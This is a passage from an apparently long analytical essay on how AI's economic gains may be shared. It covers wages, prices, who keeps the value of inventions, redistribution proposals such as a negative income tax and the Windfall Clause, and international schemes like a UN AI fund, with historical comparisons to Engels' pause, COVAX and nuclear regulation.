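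The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) takes a position between these views. It recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work through basic phones, text messages and voice calls, and says countries must adapt them to local languages and institutions. The bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments act swiftly to close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutional quality. Those gaps are most of what poor countries have struggled with for decades, so closing them swiftly is nearly as ambitious as the progress the bank describes.

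The strongest argument for working on access to AI anyway is that it doesn't have to wait for better government. Even in a badly run country, a nurse can use AI to look up a dose, a student can practise English with it, and a clinic can buy a second opinion for 4 cents. These benefits may be small compared with those of a growth miracle, but nobody knows how to produce one deliberately.

Even when a government uses AI well to target aid, someone has to supply the money. During the Covid pandemic, Togo's government used machine learning on satellite images and phone records to decide which rural people should receive emergency cash. Emily Aiken and colleagues found that this method missed 4% to 21% fewer of the people it was meant to reach than choosing the poorest areas would have. GiveDirectly, an American charity, supplied the cash.

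## Wages, prices and ownership

People in rich countries already have most of the phones, power lines and clinics that AI depends on, so its benefits should reach them sooner. But they may share those benefits very unequally. A person can gain from AI as a buyer if prices fall, as a worker if pay rises, or as an owner if investments earn more. The main argument that the gains will be shared by default is that everyone buys things and competition pushes prices down.

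### The price of light

In the mid-19th century, someone had to work about three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light. By the late 20th century, it took less than half a second. The economist William Nordhaus calculated this in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* by measuring how much light each kind of lamp gives and pricing the light instead of the fuel.

Ordinary price indexes missed most of this gain. They tracked the price of candles, then gas, then electricity, but left out the extra light a household got for its money each time it switched. Nordhaus estimates that they have overstated growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the early 1800s. Real wages may therefore have grown much more than official figures suggest.

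Lower prices can help people only with the things they buy. If AI halves the price of goods and services that take up 30% of a family's budget, the family can buy everything it bought before for 15% less. That would make up for a 15% pay cut, but not for a lost job. American households spend about a third of their budgets on housing, and AI can do little about a shortage of land in places where people want to live.

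### How much inventors keep

Nordhaus also estimated how much of an invention's value goes to its inventors. If they kept all of it, prices would stay the same when productivity rose, and profits would rise by the whole gain. Nordhaus compared productivity with profits in American businesses outside farming since the Second World War. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports that innovators initially kept about 7% of the gain. Rivals then copied or improved on their ideas, and Nordhaus estimated that this reduced the innovators' profits by about 20% a year.

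These two numbers give the inventor's share of the total value:

inventor's share = a × r / (r + d)

Here a is the share of an invention's value that the inventor keeps at first, d is the rate at which the inventor's profits fade, and r is the discount rate, which makes future money worth less than money today. Suppose an invention is worth $100 million a year to society indefinitely. At a discount rate of 9%, that is worth about $1.1 billion today. The inventor's profits start at $7 million a year and fade, so they are worth only about $24 million today, or 2.2% of the total, which is Nordhaus's estimate.

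Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average for the whole economy, and a few dominant AI companies might keep a much larger share. The last three rows of the table are hypothetical.

| Case | Kept at first | Yearly fade in profits | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's estimate | 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| A big lead that rivals soon copy | 30% | 20% | 9% |
| A big lead that lasts | 30% | 5% | 19% |
| Something close to a lasting monopoly | 60% | 5% | 39% |

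Even in the worst of these cases, the AI companies would keep less than half of the value. How long their lead lasts matters as much as how big it is, and so far leads have been short. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in about two years. Downloadable models also limit what the leading companies can charge. Competition is weaker in chips. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia, which designs most of the advanced chips for AI, kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after paying the direct cost of making its products.

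Nordhaus used his estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the benefits they create to question the dot-com boom. The value of "new economy" companies rose by roughly $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, which would have made sense if they could keep 90% of those benefits. Investors who pay very high prices for AI companies today are probably also expecting them to keep far more than 2%.

The rest of the value doesn't automatically go to workers. Buyers receive much of it, and rich people buy more than poor people. Some goes to firms that use the invention and to people who own the land those firms need. Owners in general can therefore receive a large share even when inventors receive a small one.

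### A cheap and small part of the economy

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, expects AI to become cheap enough that people stop thinking of it as the centre of the economy. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), she notes that electricity generation makes up only about 2% of British GDP and printing 0.5%, although the modern economy could not exist without either. A monastery scribe in 1450 took about two years to finish an illuminated manuscript. Within 50 years of the first printing press, Europe was producing millions of books a year, yet printing did not become the main source of growth.

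Suppose a household spends $50 a week on services that AI can provide and $50 on things that only people can provide, such as haircuts and childcare. If AI cuts the price of the first group by 90% and the household buys twice as much of it, the household spends $10 on those services and has $90 left for the rest. AI's share of the budget falls from 50% to 10%, and demand for hairdressers and childminders goes up. Coyle predicts that more of the economy's value will come from human relationships, trust and authenticity.

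This is a good reason to doubt that AI companies will end up with most of national income. It is less useful for predicting what happens to the people whose work AI takes over, since scribes lost their vocation even though printing stayed a small industry. Coyle's argument also depends on people continuing to want things from one another that machines can't supply. If households spent the extra $40 on rent in a crowded city, most of the money would go to landlords.

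### Engels' pause

The British Industrial Revolution is the most discussed example of technology raising output long before it raised most people's pay. In 2009, the economic historian Robert Allen called the delay "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory towns in 1845.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
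| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

By these figures, two generations of workers gained little, while their grandchildren did very well. Allen argues that pay lagged because factories and machines needed a lot of capital, which was scarce, so its owners earned high profits. They reinvested much of the money, and once there was enough capital, workers' pay began to keep up with output. On this account, the gains reached workers by default, but roughly 60 years late.

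Other historians doubt both the dates and the cause. Gregory Clark's wage figures, which rely heavily on building workers, show pay rising earlier and faster. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) refers to 40 years of stagnation instead of 60. In a 2022 article, Nicholas Crafts argued that labour's share of British income had hardly changed. Wages grew about as fast as output per worker when he adjusted both for the prices of what workers produced, but more slowly when he adjusted wages for the prices of what workers bought.

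Cotton workers, for example, made cloth but spent much of their pay on bread. If they made twice as much cloth but its price halved relative to bread, they could buy no more bread than before, even if their employer took no larger share. Food was expensive because of the wars with France, a fast-growing population and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports until Parliament repealed them in 1846. If Crafts is right, the modern equivalent would be workers whose pay keeps up with output but who spend the gain on higher rent. Building more homes would then help them more than taxing AI companies.

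### Bargaining power

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson argue instead that British workers began to share in the gains only once they had bargaining power and technology had changed direction. Early textile machines mostly replaced skilled workers, whereas railways and later industries created new jobs for engineers, clerks and station staff. Workers also won the right to organise, and many men won the vote.

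The timing of wage growth fits the change in technology better than the change in workers' power. Wages were growing by the 1850s, but most working men in towns could not vote until 1867, and trade unions had only about 750,000 members in 1888. The evidence that the law held down pay is better. Until 1875, an English worker who left a job before the contract ended could go to prison. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found in 2013 that after Parliament abolished this penalty, wages rose more in the counties that had prosecuted more workers.

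Bargaining power therefore probably mattered, though perhaps more for how much workers gained than for when the gains began. Allen's explanation supports letting firms build up capital quickly. A government could do that while also giving workers more say and directing invention towards tools that make people more useful, as Acemoglu and Johnson favour.

### Anthropic's scenarios

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) used a model of the US economy to estimate how different kinds of AI progress would affect pay by 2030. They wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, and did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

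The model divides the economy into tasks, each done by people or by capital, which includes computers. When AI takes over a task instead of helping a worker with it, the income from that task goes to the owners of capital. In the model, AI directly affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62% of American workers. It affects everyone else, from electricians to care assistants, only through changes in the rest of the economy.

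| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive work, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other work, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
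| Capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32.4% higher than it would have been without AI, but labour receives 45.2% of it instead of 60%. Labour income is therefore 0.452 × 1.324 = 0.598 of what GDP would have been without AI, compared with 0.600 otherwise. Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway, and essentially all of the increase in GDP goes to owners of capital. Those gains would be unevenly distributed, because the richest tenth of American households own about two-thirds of household wealth, while the poorer half own only about 2.5%.

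Pay also shifts substantially between workers, although the total is unchanged. An electrician's pay is a third higher than it would have been. Cognitive workers earn 11.5% less than they would have, and 21.5% fewer people have cognitive jobs than in mid-2026. Together these changes reduce the total pay of cognitive occupations by 31%.

The estimate that compensation would take 9% of GDP comes from that loss. Without AI, labour would receive 60% of GDP, and cognitive workers would receive 62% of that, or about 37% of GDP. A 31% fall in their income equals about 11.6% of GDP without AI. Since AI makes GDP 32.4% larger, that is about 9% of GDP with AI, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. The economy gains nearly three times as much as these workers lose, so compensation is affordable. But Korinek and colleagues note that no government has paid transfers on this scale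 in response to technological change.

The results depend heavily on how fast the economy can add computers, power and other capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9% lower than without AI if capital is slow to expand, because its owners can charge more for it, and 30% higher if capital can expand without limit at the usual return. This is close to Allen's explanation of Engels' pause, and it means faster permits for power lines and data centres could raise workers' pay.

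Less capable AI could be worse for workers than the extreme case. Korinek and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI automates a lot of work but is only somewhat better at it than people, and capital is slow to expand. In that case, GDP is 7.2% higher than without AI, but compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain.

The model leaves out several things that could make the benefits of AI harder to share. It assumes competitive markets, so it doesn't cover how a few dominant AI companies would affect prices. It also assumes that people who change occupation immediately earn the full wage of their new one, whereas displaced workers usually take losses of 10% to 20% when they find another job. Finally, it omits advances in robotics, which could hold down the electrician's pay.

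### Tabarrok's reply

The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks people worry too much about the labour share. In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), he calculates how far it could fall over ten years without reducing workers' total income:

lowest safe labour share = 60% × (1.02 / (1 + g))¹⁰

If the economy would have grown by 2% a year without AI, the labour share can fall to 45% at 5% growth with AI, or to 28% at 10% growth, before workers' total income drops below what it would have been without AI. Tabarrok also considers a scenario based on Amodei's views, in which growth reaches 10% and the labour share falls to 22.9%. The government would then need to transfer only 5.3% of GDP to workers to make up the difference.

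The arithmetic is right, but the target is low. Workers who end up where they would have been without AI have received none of its benefits, even though the economy is more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. To restore labour's original 60% share in that scenario, the government would have to transfer about 37% of GDP. A society could reasonably choose a target between these two, and that choice matters more than the exact forecast.

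Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, also answers the claim that compensating cognitive workers would be unprecedented. He says part of the adjustment will happen through retirement, since young people can become nurses instead of accountants and no accountant has to retrain. He admits this won't help much by 2030. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year, or nearly 9% between mid-2026 and 2030, while cognitive employment falls by 21.5% in the extreme scenario. Over ten years a quarter of workers would retire, which could absorb a fall of that size if it happened slowly.

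Tabarrok would also move taxes from wages to consumption. If workers receive 45% of national income and do 45% of the spending, each dollar moved saves them $1 in wage tax and costs them 45 cents in consumption tax, so they gain 55 cents. A shift worth 5% of GDP would give them 2.75% of GDP. But that result depends on owners of capital spending their gains. If they reinvest most of those gains and workers still do 70% of the spending, workers gain only 30 cents per dollar.

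He gives two examples of governments finding large sums quickly. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slave owners about 5% of GDP after abolishing slavery. The British example shows who tends to get such payments, since the people who had been enslaved received nothing.

### If machines could do everything

Tabarrok's argument depends on people keeping a useful, if smaller, place in the economy. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect that if AI and robots could do all work, inequality would keep growing, because nearly all income would come from capital and rich people's capital grows faster. Rich people save more of their income and can hire better money managers. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones.

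Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that this requires extreme assumptions. Either people must have no comparative advantage in any task, or capital must keep earning enough to make people save more, however much capital already exists. Normally each extra machine adds less than the last one, so investors eventually stop building more. Albrecht's objection is persuasive for the next decade or so, when many physical and personal jobs will probably still need people. It is weaker for the long run, because AI companies are trying to make the first assumption true.

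### Proposals for sharing

On 13 July 2026, Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab published an open letter whose signatories say institutions "must act now" on AI's economic effects. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed too. In the letter's four sentences, the signatories ask leaders to steer AI to complement people, but people who would disagree about almost any particular tax could sign such a short text. Bengio, who signed the letter, separately warned that "letting market forces play out" risked leaving most citizens behind.

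Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz made a similar demand years earlier in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, writing that it is too easy to say that progress can make everybody better off, and that economists must also explain how to make it happen. In *Transformative AI*, Korinek (2026) sees steering as a useful addition to redistribution, but thinks it becomes less useful as labour becomes less important.

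*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), written for the DeepMind Institute, part of Google DeepMind, reviews eleven policies. It considers how far each policy would protect people's welfare, how much say it would give them, whether it would work in very different economic futures, and how easily a government could introduce it. The table compares four common proposals on the same criteria, but the judgements in it are not from the paper.

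| Proposal | Welfare | People's say | Different futures | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative income tax | Guarantees a minimum income | Cash to spend freely, but the amount depends on each government | Payments rise automatically as earnings fall | Can use the existing tax system, but costs a lot |
| Lower taxes on wages, higher taxes on consumption | Helps people with jobs | Little change | Helps fewer people as jobs disappear | Fairly easy, though pensioners would object |
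| Tax on AI use | Depends on how the government spends the money | Little change | Revenue grows with AI use | Users may switch to foreign or downloaded models |
| Public or personal stakes in companies | Small payments at first | People own part of the economy | Pays more if profits are high | Someone has to buy or donate the shares |

A negative income tax pays people whose earnings fall below a set level. Suppose the government guarantees $15,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone with no earnings receives $15,000, someone who earns $20,000 receives $5,000, and payments stop at $30,000. A longer Google DeepMind paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares 24 policies and recommends a negative income tax as the foundation, with targeted industrial policy to support it.

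The usual objection to a negative income tax is that people will work less. In an American trial that reported in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group, a real but small reduction that would matter even less in an economy with too few jobs. However, a negative income tax would not restore an accountant's old salary, so it protects people from poverty better than it compensates them for their losses.

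Some of the companies that sell AI support taxing it directly. City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’* reports that OpenAI wants governments to rely less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on profits, capital gains and automated work. Irwin and colleagues would add a surcharge to each purchase of model use. Either tax would make useful AI more expensive, including for clinics and schools. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prefer to tax consumption while people still buy most of what the economy produces, because taxing the tools of production makes the whole economy poorer. They would turn to taxing AI's own capital if AI systems began to use a growing share of output themselves.

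One argument for taxing automation is that firms may automate more than is good for them as a group. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but most of the worker's lost spending would have gone to other firms. Santens (2026) takes this argument from a paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas and uses it in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax* to support a tax that firms could avoid by sharing their gains through shorter hours or lower prices. The argument is strongest if total spending falls, and weaker if owners spend their profits or the government replaces the lost wages.

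Public ownership most directly addresses the problem that few people own much capital. Epoch AI, a research group, distinguishes between giving citizens their own shares, perhaps with limits on selling them, and having a government fund own the shares for everyone. Norway's fund, the best known, is worth roughly $2 trillion for 5.6 million people, but it grew over three decades from oil money that the state already controlled. A fund that pays out 4% of its value each year must be worth 2.25 times GDP to pay out 9% of GDP. For the United States, that would be almost $70 trillion at its current GDP. A fund started now could therefore add to other payments in the 2030s but could hardly replace them. It would also make the government a part-owner of the companies it regulates.

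Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, thinks governments already have the tools they need, such as unemployment insurance and pensions. Most Americans don't have a job at any given time, because they are children, retired, ill or caring for someone, and existing programmes already support many of them. Higher productivity makes those programmes easier to afford, but most of them would have to become much larger, which takes a new political decision.

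### Choosing when to pay

Governments that wait for mass unemployment could respond too late, because AI could reduce pay without reducing employment much. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, if wages adjust freely, cognitive workers earn 42% less than they otherwise would, but only 2.6% of them are unemployed. Imas expects the effects of AI to appear in wages before employment. Amodei proposes measures that depend on how high unemployment gets, from better insurance to basic income and shares in AI's profits. Anthropic has promised $350 million towards this work, including $200 million for research on which policies help. A scheme that responded to falling earnings as well as lost jobs would also cover workers who stay employed but earn less.

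Payments also have to continue when governments change. British workers in the 19th century could strike, but people whose work AI has taken over would have to rely on their votes. Retired people can't strike either, yet public pensions have lasted for generations because almost everyone expects to need one. Narrower schemes have been less durable. In 1962 the United States created a programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, but it stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022 because Congress let its authority lapse. Help for displaced accountants and office staff could end the same way if nobody else is eligible, so they may be protected for longer by a scheme that also covers electricians and nurses.

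## How deliberate coordination works and fails

A government can tax its own citizens to pay for pensions, but nobody can tax a country that refuses to help pay for something the whole world enjoys. Sharing AI's benefits between countries therefore depends on agreements that governments and companies join by choice. These agreements take money and years of officials' time, and some do harm, so a gap in the market is not enough reason to attempt one. A joint effort is worth its cost when:

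p × G > C + (1 − p) × H

G is what a coordination effort would add to the benefits that arrive by default, p is the chance that it works, C is its cost, and H is the harm it does if it fails, for example by making companies wait for a scheme that never starts. Suppose G is $10 billion, C is $1 billion and H is $2 billion. With a 30% chance of success, the expected gain, pG, is $3 billion and the expected loss, C + (1 − p)H, is $2.4 billion, so the effort is worth trying. At 20%, the figures are $2 billion and $2.6 billion, so it isn't. Two people who agree about what markets get wrong can still disagree about whether to act, because one of them trusts governments less and so gives p a lower value.

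### The collective-action problem

Even an effort that passes this test may never begin, because each participant would rather let the others pay. Suppose two countries can each spend $6 billion to build half of a shared database of drug-trial results. Each half is worth $4 billion to each country, whoever pays for it.

| | B pays | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | A gains $2 billion, B gains $2 billion | A loses $2 billion, B gains $4 billion |
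| A doesn't pay | A gains $4 billion, B loses $2 billion | Neither gains anything |

If both pay, each spends $6 billion and gets $8 billion in benefits. But whatever B does, A is $2 billion better off not paying, and the same is true for B. So neither pays, and each misses out on a net gain of $2 billion.

Repeated dealings can change this. Suppose the countries decide again every year, and each stops paying for good if the other skips a payment. A country that skips a payment gains $4 billion that year and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps paying gains $2 billion a year. Paying is the better choice if the programme has more than a 50% chance of continuing each year. This works only if each country can see what the other has paid.

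One large beneficiary can also solve the problem alone. If each half of the database were worth $7 billion to A, A would pay $12 billion for both halves and gain $2 billion, and B would get $8 billion of benefit for free. Smallpox eradication was similar, since it saved rich countries more than it cost.

Suppose two countries could each pay for half of a shared database. With a conditional pledge, each promises to pay only if the other does. Neither can then get the other's half for free, so both pay. The promises have to be binding, as they were for the pneumococcal vaccine. Among 190 countries, requiring everyone to pay would give each country a veto, so treaties usually take effect once enough countries have joined. The rest can again benefit without paying.

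Members may therefore want to penalise outsiders. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France, in a message to a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, argued that countries should make agreement with the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security a condition of access to their markets. That would give a company a selfish reason to sign. By contrast, signatories of COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, which promotes AI for climate action, affirm that its objectives "create no new obligations". Such a pledge may help willing governments work together, but it doesn't change the incentives in the table.

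### Four proposals for sharing AI's benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that rich countries and AI companies could share: the inputs to AI, such as chips and data; access to finished models; and money. The table lists these options alongside three more specific proposals.

| Proposal | Who must agree | What enforces it | Paid by late 2026 |
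|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Each AI company | Contract law, if the company has signed a binding promise | Nothing |
| Options in Dennis and colleagues | Companies for cheaper access, governments for chips and aid | Mostly reputation | Scattered projects and discounts |
| UN global fund for AI | Each donor, separately | Nothing, because contributions are voluntary | Nothing, because the fund doesn't exist yet |
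| Amodei's coalition | The leading democracies and the countries they invite | The coalition can cut off chips and models | Nothing under this plan |

### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. An AI company would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits it made. The profit thresholds for giving are set as shares of world output, so they rise as the world economy grows. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the slice of profit above its threshold. The example below uses hypothetical rates and assumes world output of $120 trillion.

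| Slice of yearly profit | Share of world output | Part given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion | Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above $12 trillion | Above 10% | 50% |

Apple earned about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year and would have owed nothing. A company earning $2 trillion would owe 1% of $1.08 trillion and 20% of $800 billion, or about $171 billion. That is roughly four-fifths of what rich countries gave in official aid in 2024, and about $21 per person worldwide.

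A company gives up little by signing early, since it will probably never earn enough for the promise to apply, and it gains goodwill immediately. But if it later made $2 trillion in profit, it could hire the best lawyers to move that profit somewhere the promise doesn't cover, and its shareholders would want it to.

OpenAI came closest to testing the idea. When it set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to its nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the limit in October 2025, after investors had pressed for ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received about 26% of the company instead. The nonprofit could get more from this stake than it would have under the limit if OpenAI is moderately successful, but probably much less in the extreme case that the limit was meant for. The nonprofit got as much as it did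 partly because the attorneys general of California and Delaware can protect a charity's assets, whereas no one has that role for a promise made to the whole world unless its drafters appoint someone.

### Sharing access, chips and money

Dennis and colleagues take seriously the possibility that sharing schemes may be unnecessary. In January 2025, a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries, and no leading developer charged less in poorer places. That August, OpenAI began selling a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees, or about $4.50, a month. It did so without an international agreement, because a company can earn more by selling to many customers at a low price than to a few at a high price.

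Markets are less likely to distribute chips widely. A university in Malawi can't outbid an American data centre operator, and a donor who gave it chips would also have to provide power, data and engineers to make them of much use. Chips are also what the leading AI countries least want to give away. The United States restricts chip exports to China, and wider access would make it easier for someone to build a dangerous system. Dennis and colleagues therefore suggest starting with low-risk help, such as internet connections and tools for health or farming.

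Money is the most flexible resource to share, but also the easiest to withhold. Rich countries have a long-standing target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, but only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023. Sums aimed at AI have been small. In 2023, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners promised $100 million for AI programmes in Africa. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export bank approved nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI, which is closer to sales promotion than to sharing.

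### The UN's global fund

In September 2024, an expert body advising the UN recommended a global fund for AI to "put a floor under the AI divide". The UN's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no computing power or trained staff to those that build leading models. In the bottom two tiers, returns are often too low to attract enough private investment. That is a good argument for public money, since the market could take a long time to reach these countries.

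Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes a proposed fund that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and move some countries up from the lowest tier within two to four years. Governments and philanthropists would supply most of the money. Large technology platforms might also donate 0.01% to 0.05% of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, they would need $2 trillion of those transactions to raise $1 billion.

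António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has since asked for the full $3 billion, which he called less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN India. Split evenly among 50 countries, that would be $60 million each. This could pay for training, data collection and a modest computing centre, but not for building a leading model.

In July 2026 Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund and that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a related training network (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). The fund was still a proposal at the Barbados summit in late November, and he was due to leave office at the end of December. Summit participants also suggested regional pools of AI chips (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

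The United States has the most money to give and is wary of the UN's role. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In the same weeks, the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The theory predicts this pattern, because two countries that deal with each other constantly and both fear an accident can agree more easily than 190 donors and recipients.

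### Amodei's coalition

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests that democracies should form a coalition, secure a lead in AI, and use it to gain military superiority (the stick) while offering a share of AI's benefits (the carrot) to countries that support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the United States began sharing civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s.

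The coalition could exclude countries that don't cooperate, which the UN fund is not designed to do. It could also enforce its terms better than Atoms for Peace did, because a company can cut off access to an AI model within hours. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States, and neither country could take back what it had supplied.

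But the same power makes the offer less attractive. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones, and the sudden loss of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 showed foreign users how quickly access can end. An autocracy's rulers would also have to accept help from a coalition that wants to change how they govern. If they refuse, their people, who had no say, also lose the medicines.

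### Does everyone have a claim to benefit?

Amodei treats the benefits as something to offer in exchange for support, whereas Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think everyone already has a moral claim to them. They give five arguments in their 2026 paper.

The first argument is based on human rights. People have rights to basic goods such as food, health and education, so if a technology is the best feasible way to provide them, those who control it may have a duty to help. The main objection is that this argument no longer applies once people's basic needs are met. It supports giving a poor child a malaria diagnosis, but not sharing profits in a world without poverty.

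The second argument is that people who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. AI companies can reply that the sacrifice isn't little, since building a leading model costs billions of dollars. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that it is small relative to the possible gain. Their answer is risky, because a large enough gain would then justify almost any sacrifice.

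They also appeal to luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country, and no child chooses where to be born. Critics such as the philosopher Robert Nozick would accept that this is bad luck but deny that it creates an obligation for people who didn't cause it.

The fourth argument is that AI companies owe something back because they build on centuries of science, and on data, schools and power grids that other people provide. This argument is hard to extend to everyone alive, including young children and people on remote islands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that nobody can separate out each person's contribution, so sharing widely is the best practical answer. That is a reason to be generous about who counts as a contributor, but it doesn't show that everyone contributed.

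A final argument is that the rules of the world economy bind everyone and favour rich countries, so those who gain from them should help to put things right. But the philosopher Thomas Nagel has argued that full duties of economic justice exist only between people who share a state. Even if he is wrong, the obvious remedy for unfair trade rules is to change them.

The human rights argument is probably the most persuasive, because it relies on the least disputed premises and covers the most urgent needs. None of the five arguments shows that a treaty or fund is the right method. Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh accept that ordinary sales can satisfy the claim if people really benefit, and that inventors may deserve more than others. They reject only the idea that inventors may keep all the benefits.

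### COVAX

Someone can accept these claims and still argue against coordination on the grounds that joint efforts often fail the people they are meant to help. COVAX is a painful recent example. Gavi, WHO and other international health organisations set it up in 2020 so that countries could buy Covid vaccines together and share them fairly. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered a little under half of that. At the end of the year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

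COVAX had to raise money before it could sign large vaccine contracts, while rich governments ordered directly from manufacturers in 2020. Many of those governments outbid COVAX while also funding it. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India held back exports for most of 2021 to vaccinate its own people. Donated doses often arrived close to their expiry date. In December 2021 alone, poor countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mainly for that reason.

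COVAX looks better when measured against the default. It eventually supplied nearly 2 billion doses, including about three-quarters of those low-income countries received. Its first shipment reached Ghana 11 weeks after Britain began vaccinating, compared with a wait of about 20 years for the hepatitis B vaccine. But its founders had designed it on the assumption that rich countries would wait their turn. A similar scheme for AI chips would face the same problem in a shortage, unless its members had bound themselves in advance not to buy ahead of it.

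### Nuclear power

Coordination can also stop a benefit that was already arriving. American utilities ordered dozens of nuclear reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s. Costs then rose steeply, partly because regulators changed the requirements for plants already under construction, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012.

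American rules also require operators to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limit. Critics say a plant never counts as safe enough under this rule, because any saving makes another precaution look affordable.

Delays in building nuclear reactors also led to deaths. Our World in Data, a research publication, puts deaths from coal power at about 25 per terawatt-hour, mostly from air pollution, and deaths from nuclear power at 0.03, including the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so using coal instead would cause about 200 deaths a year, though fewer if the coal plant had modern filters. The public blames regulators for accidents but rarely for reactors that never get built, which gives regulators a stronger incentive to prevent accidents than to avoid delays. Officials who review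 AI-designed drugs and companies that filter biology questions face the same incentive.

Regulation was only one cause of the rise in the cost of building American nuclear plants. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that much of the rise came from engineering, supervision and falling productivity on building sites. Governments can also speed up nuclear power. France's state-owned utility built standard designs in large numbers, and nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from under 10% in the mid-1970s to about three-quarters by 1990.

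### Capture by incumbents

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often end up controlling the agencies meant to regulate them. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $1 each and gives the money to five companies. Each company gains $20 million, enough to pay a team of lobbyists to defend the rule, while few customers would spend an afternoon fighting over $1.

The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, decided which airlines could fly between states. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start a scheduled airline and approved none. Flights within California, which the board didn't control, often cost about half as much as similar flights between states. Congress ended most of these controls in 1978.

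AI rules could work the same way. In May 2023 Altman asked US senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models. If a licence cost $10 million in tests and paperwork, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a new company might never start. Altman did suggest exempting smaller models, which would reduce the problem as long as regulators kept the threshold up to date with the technology.

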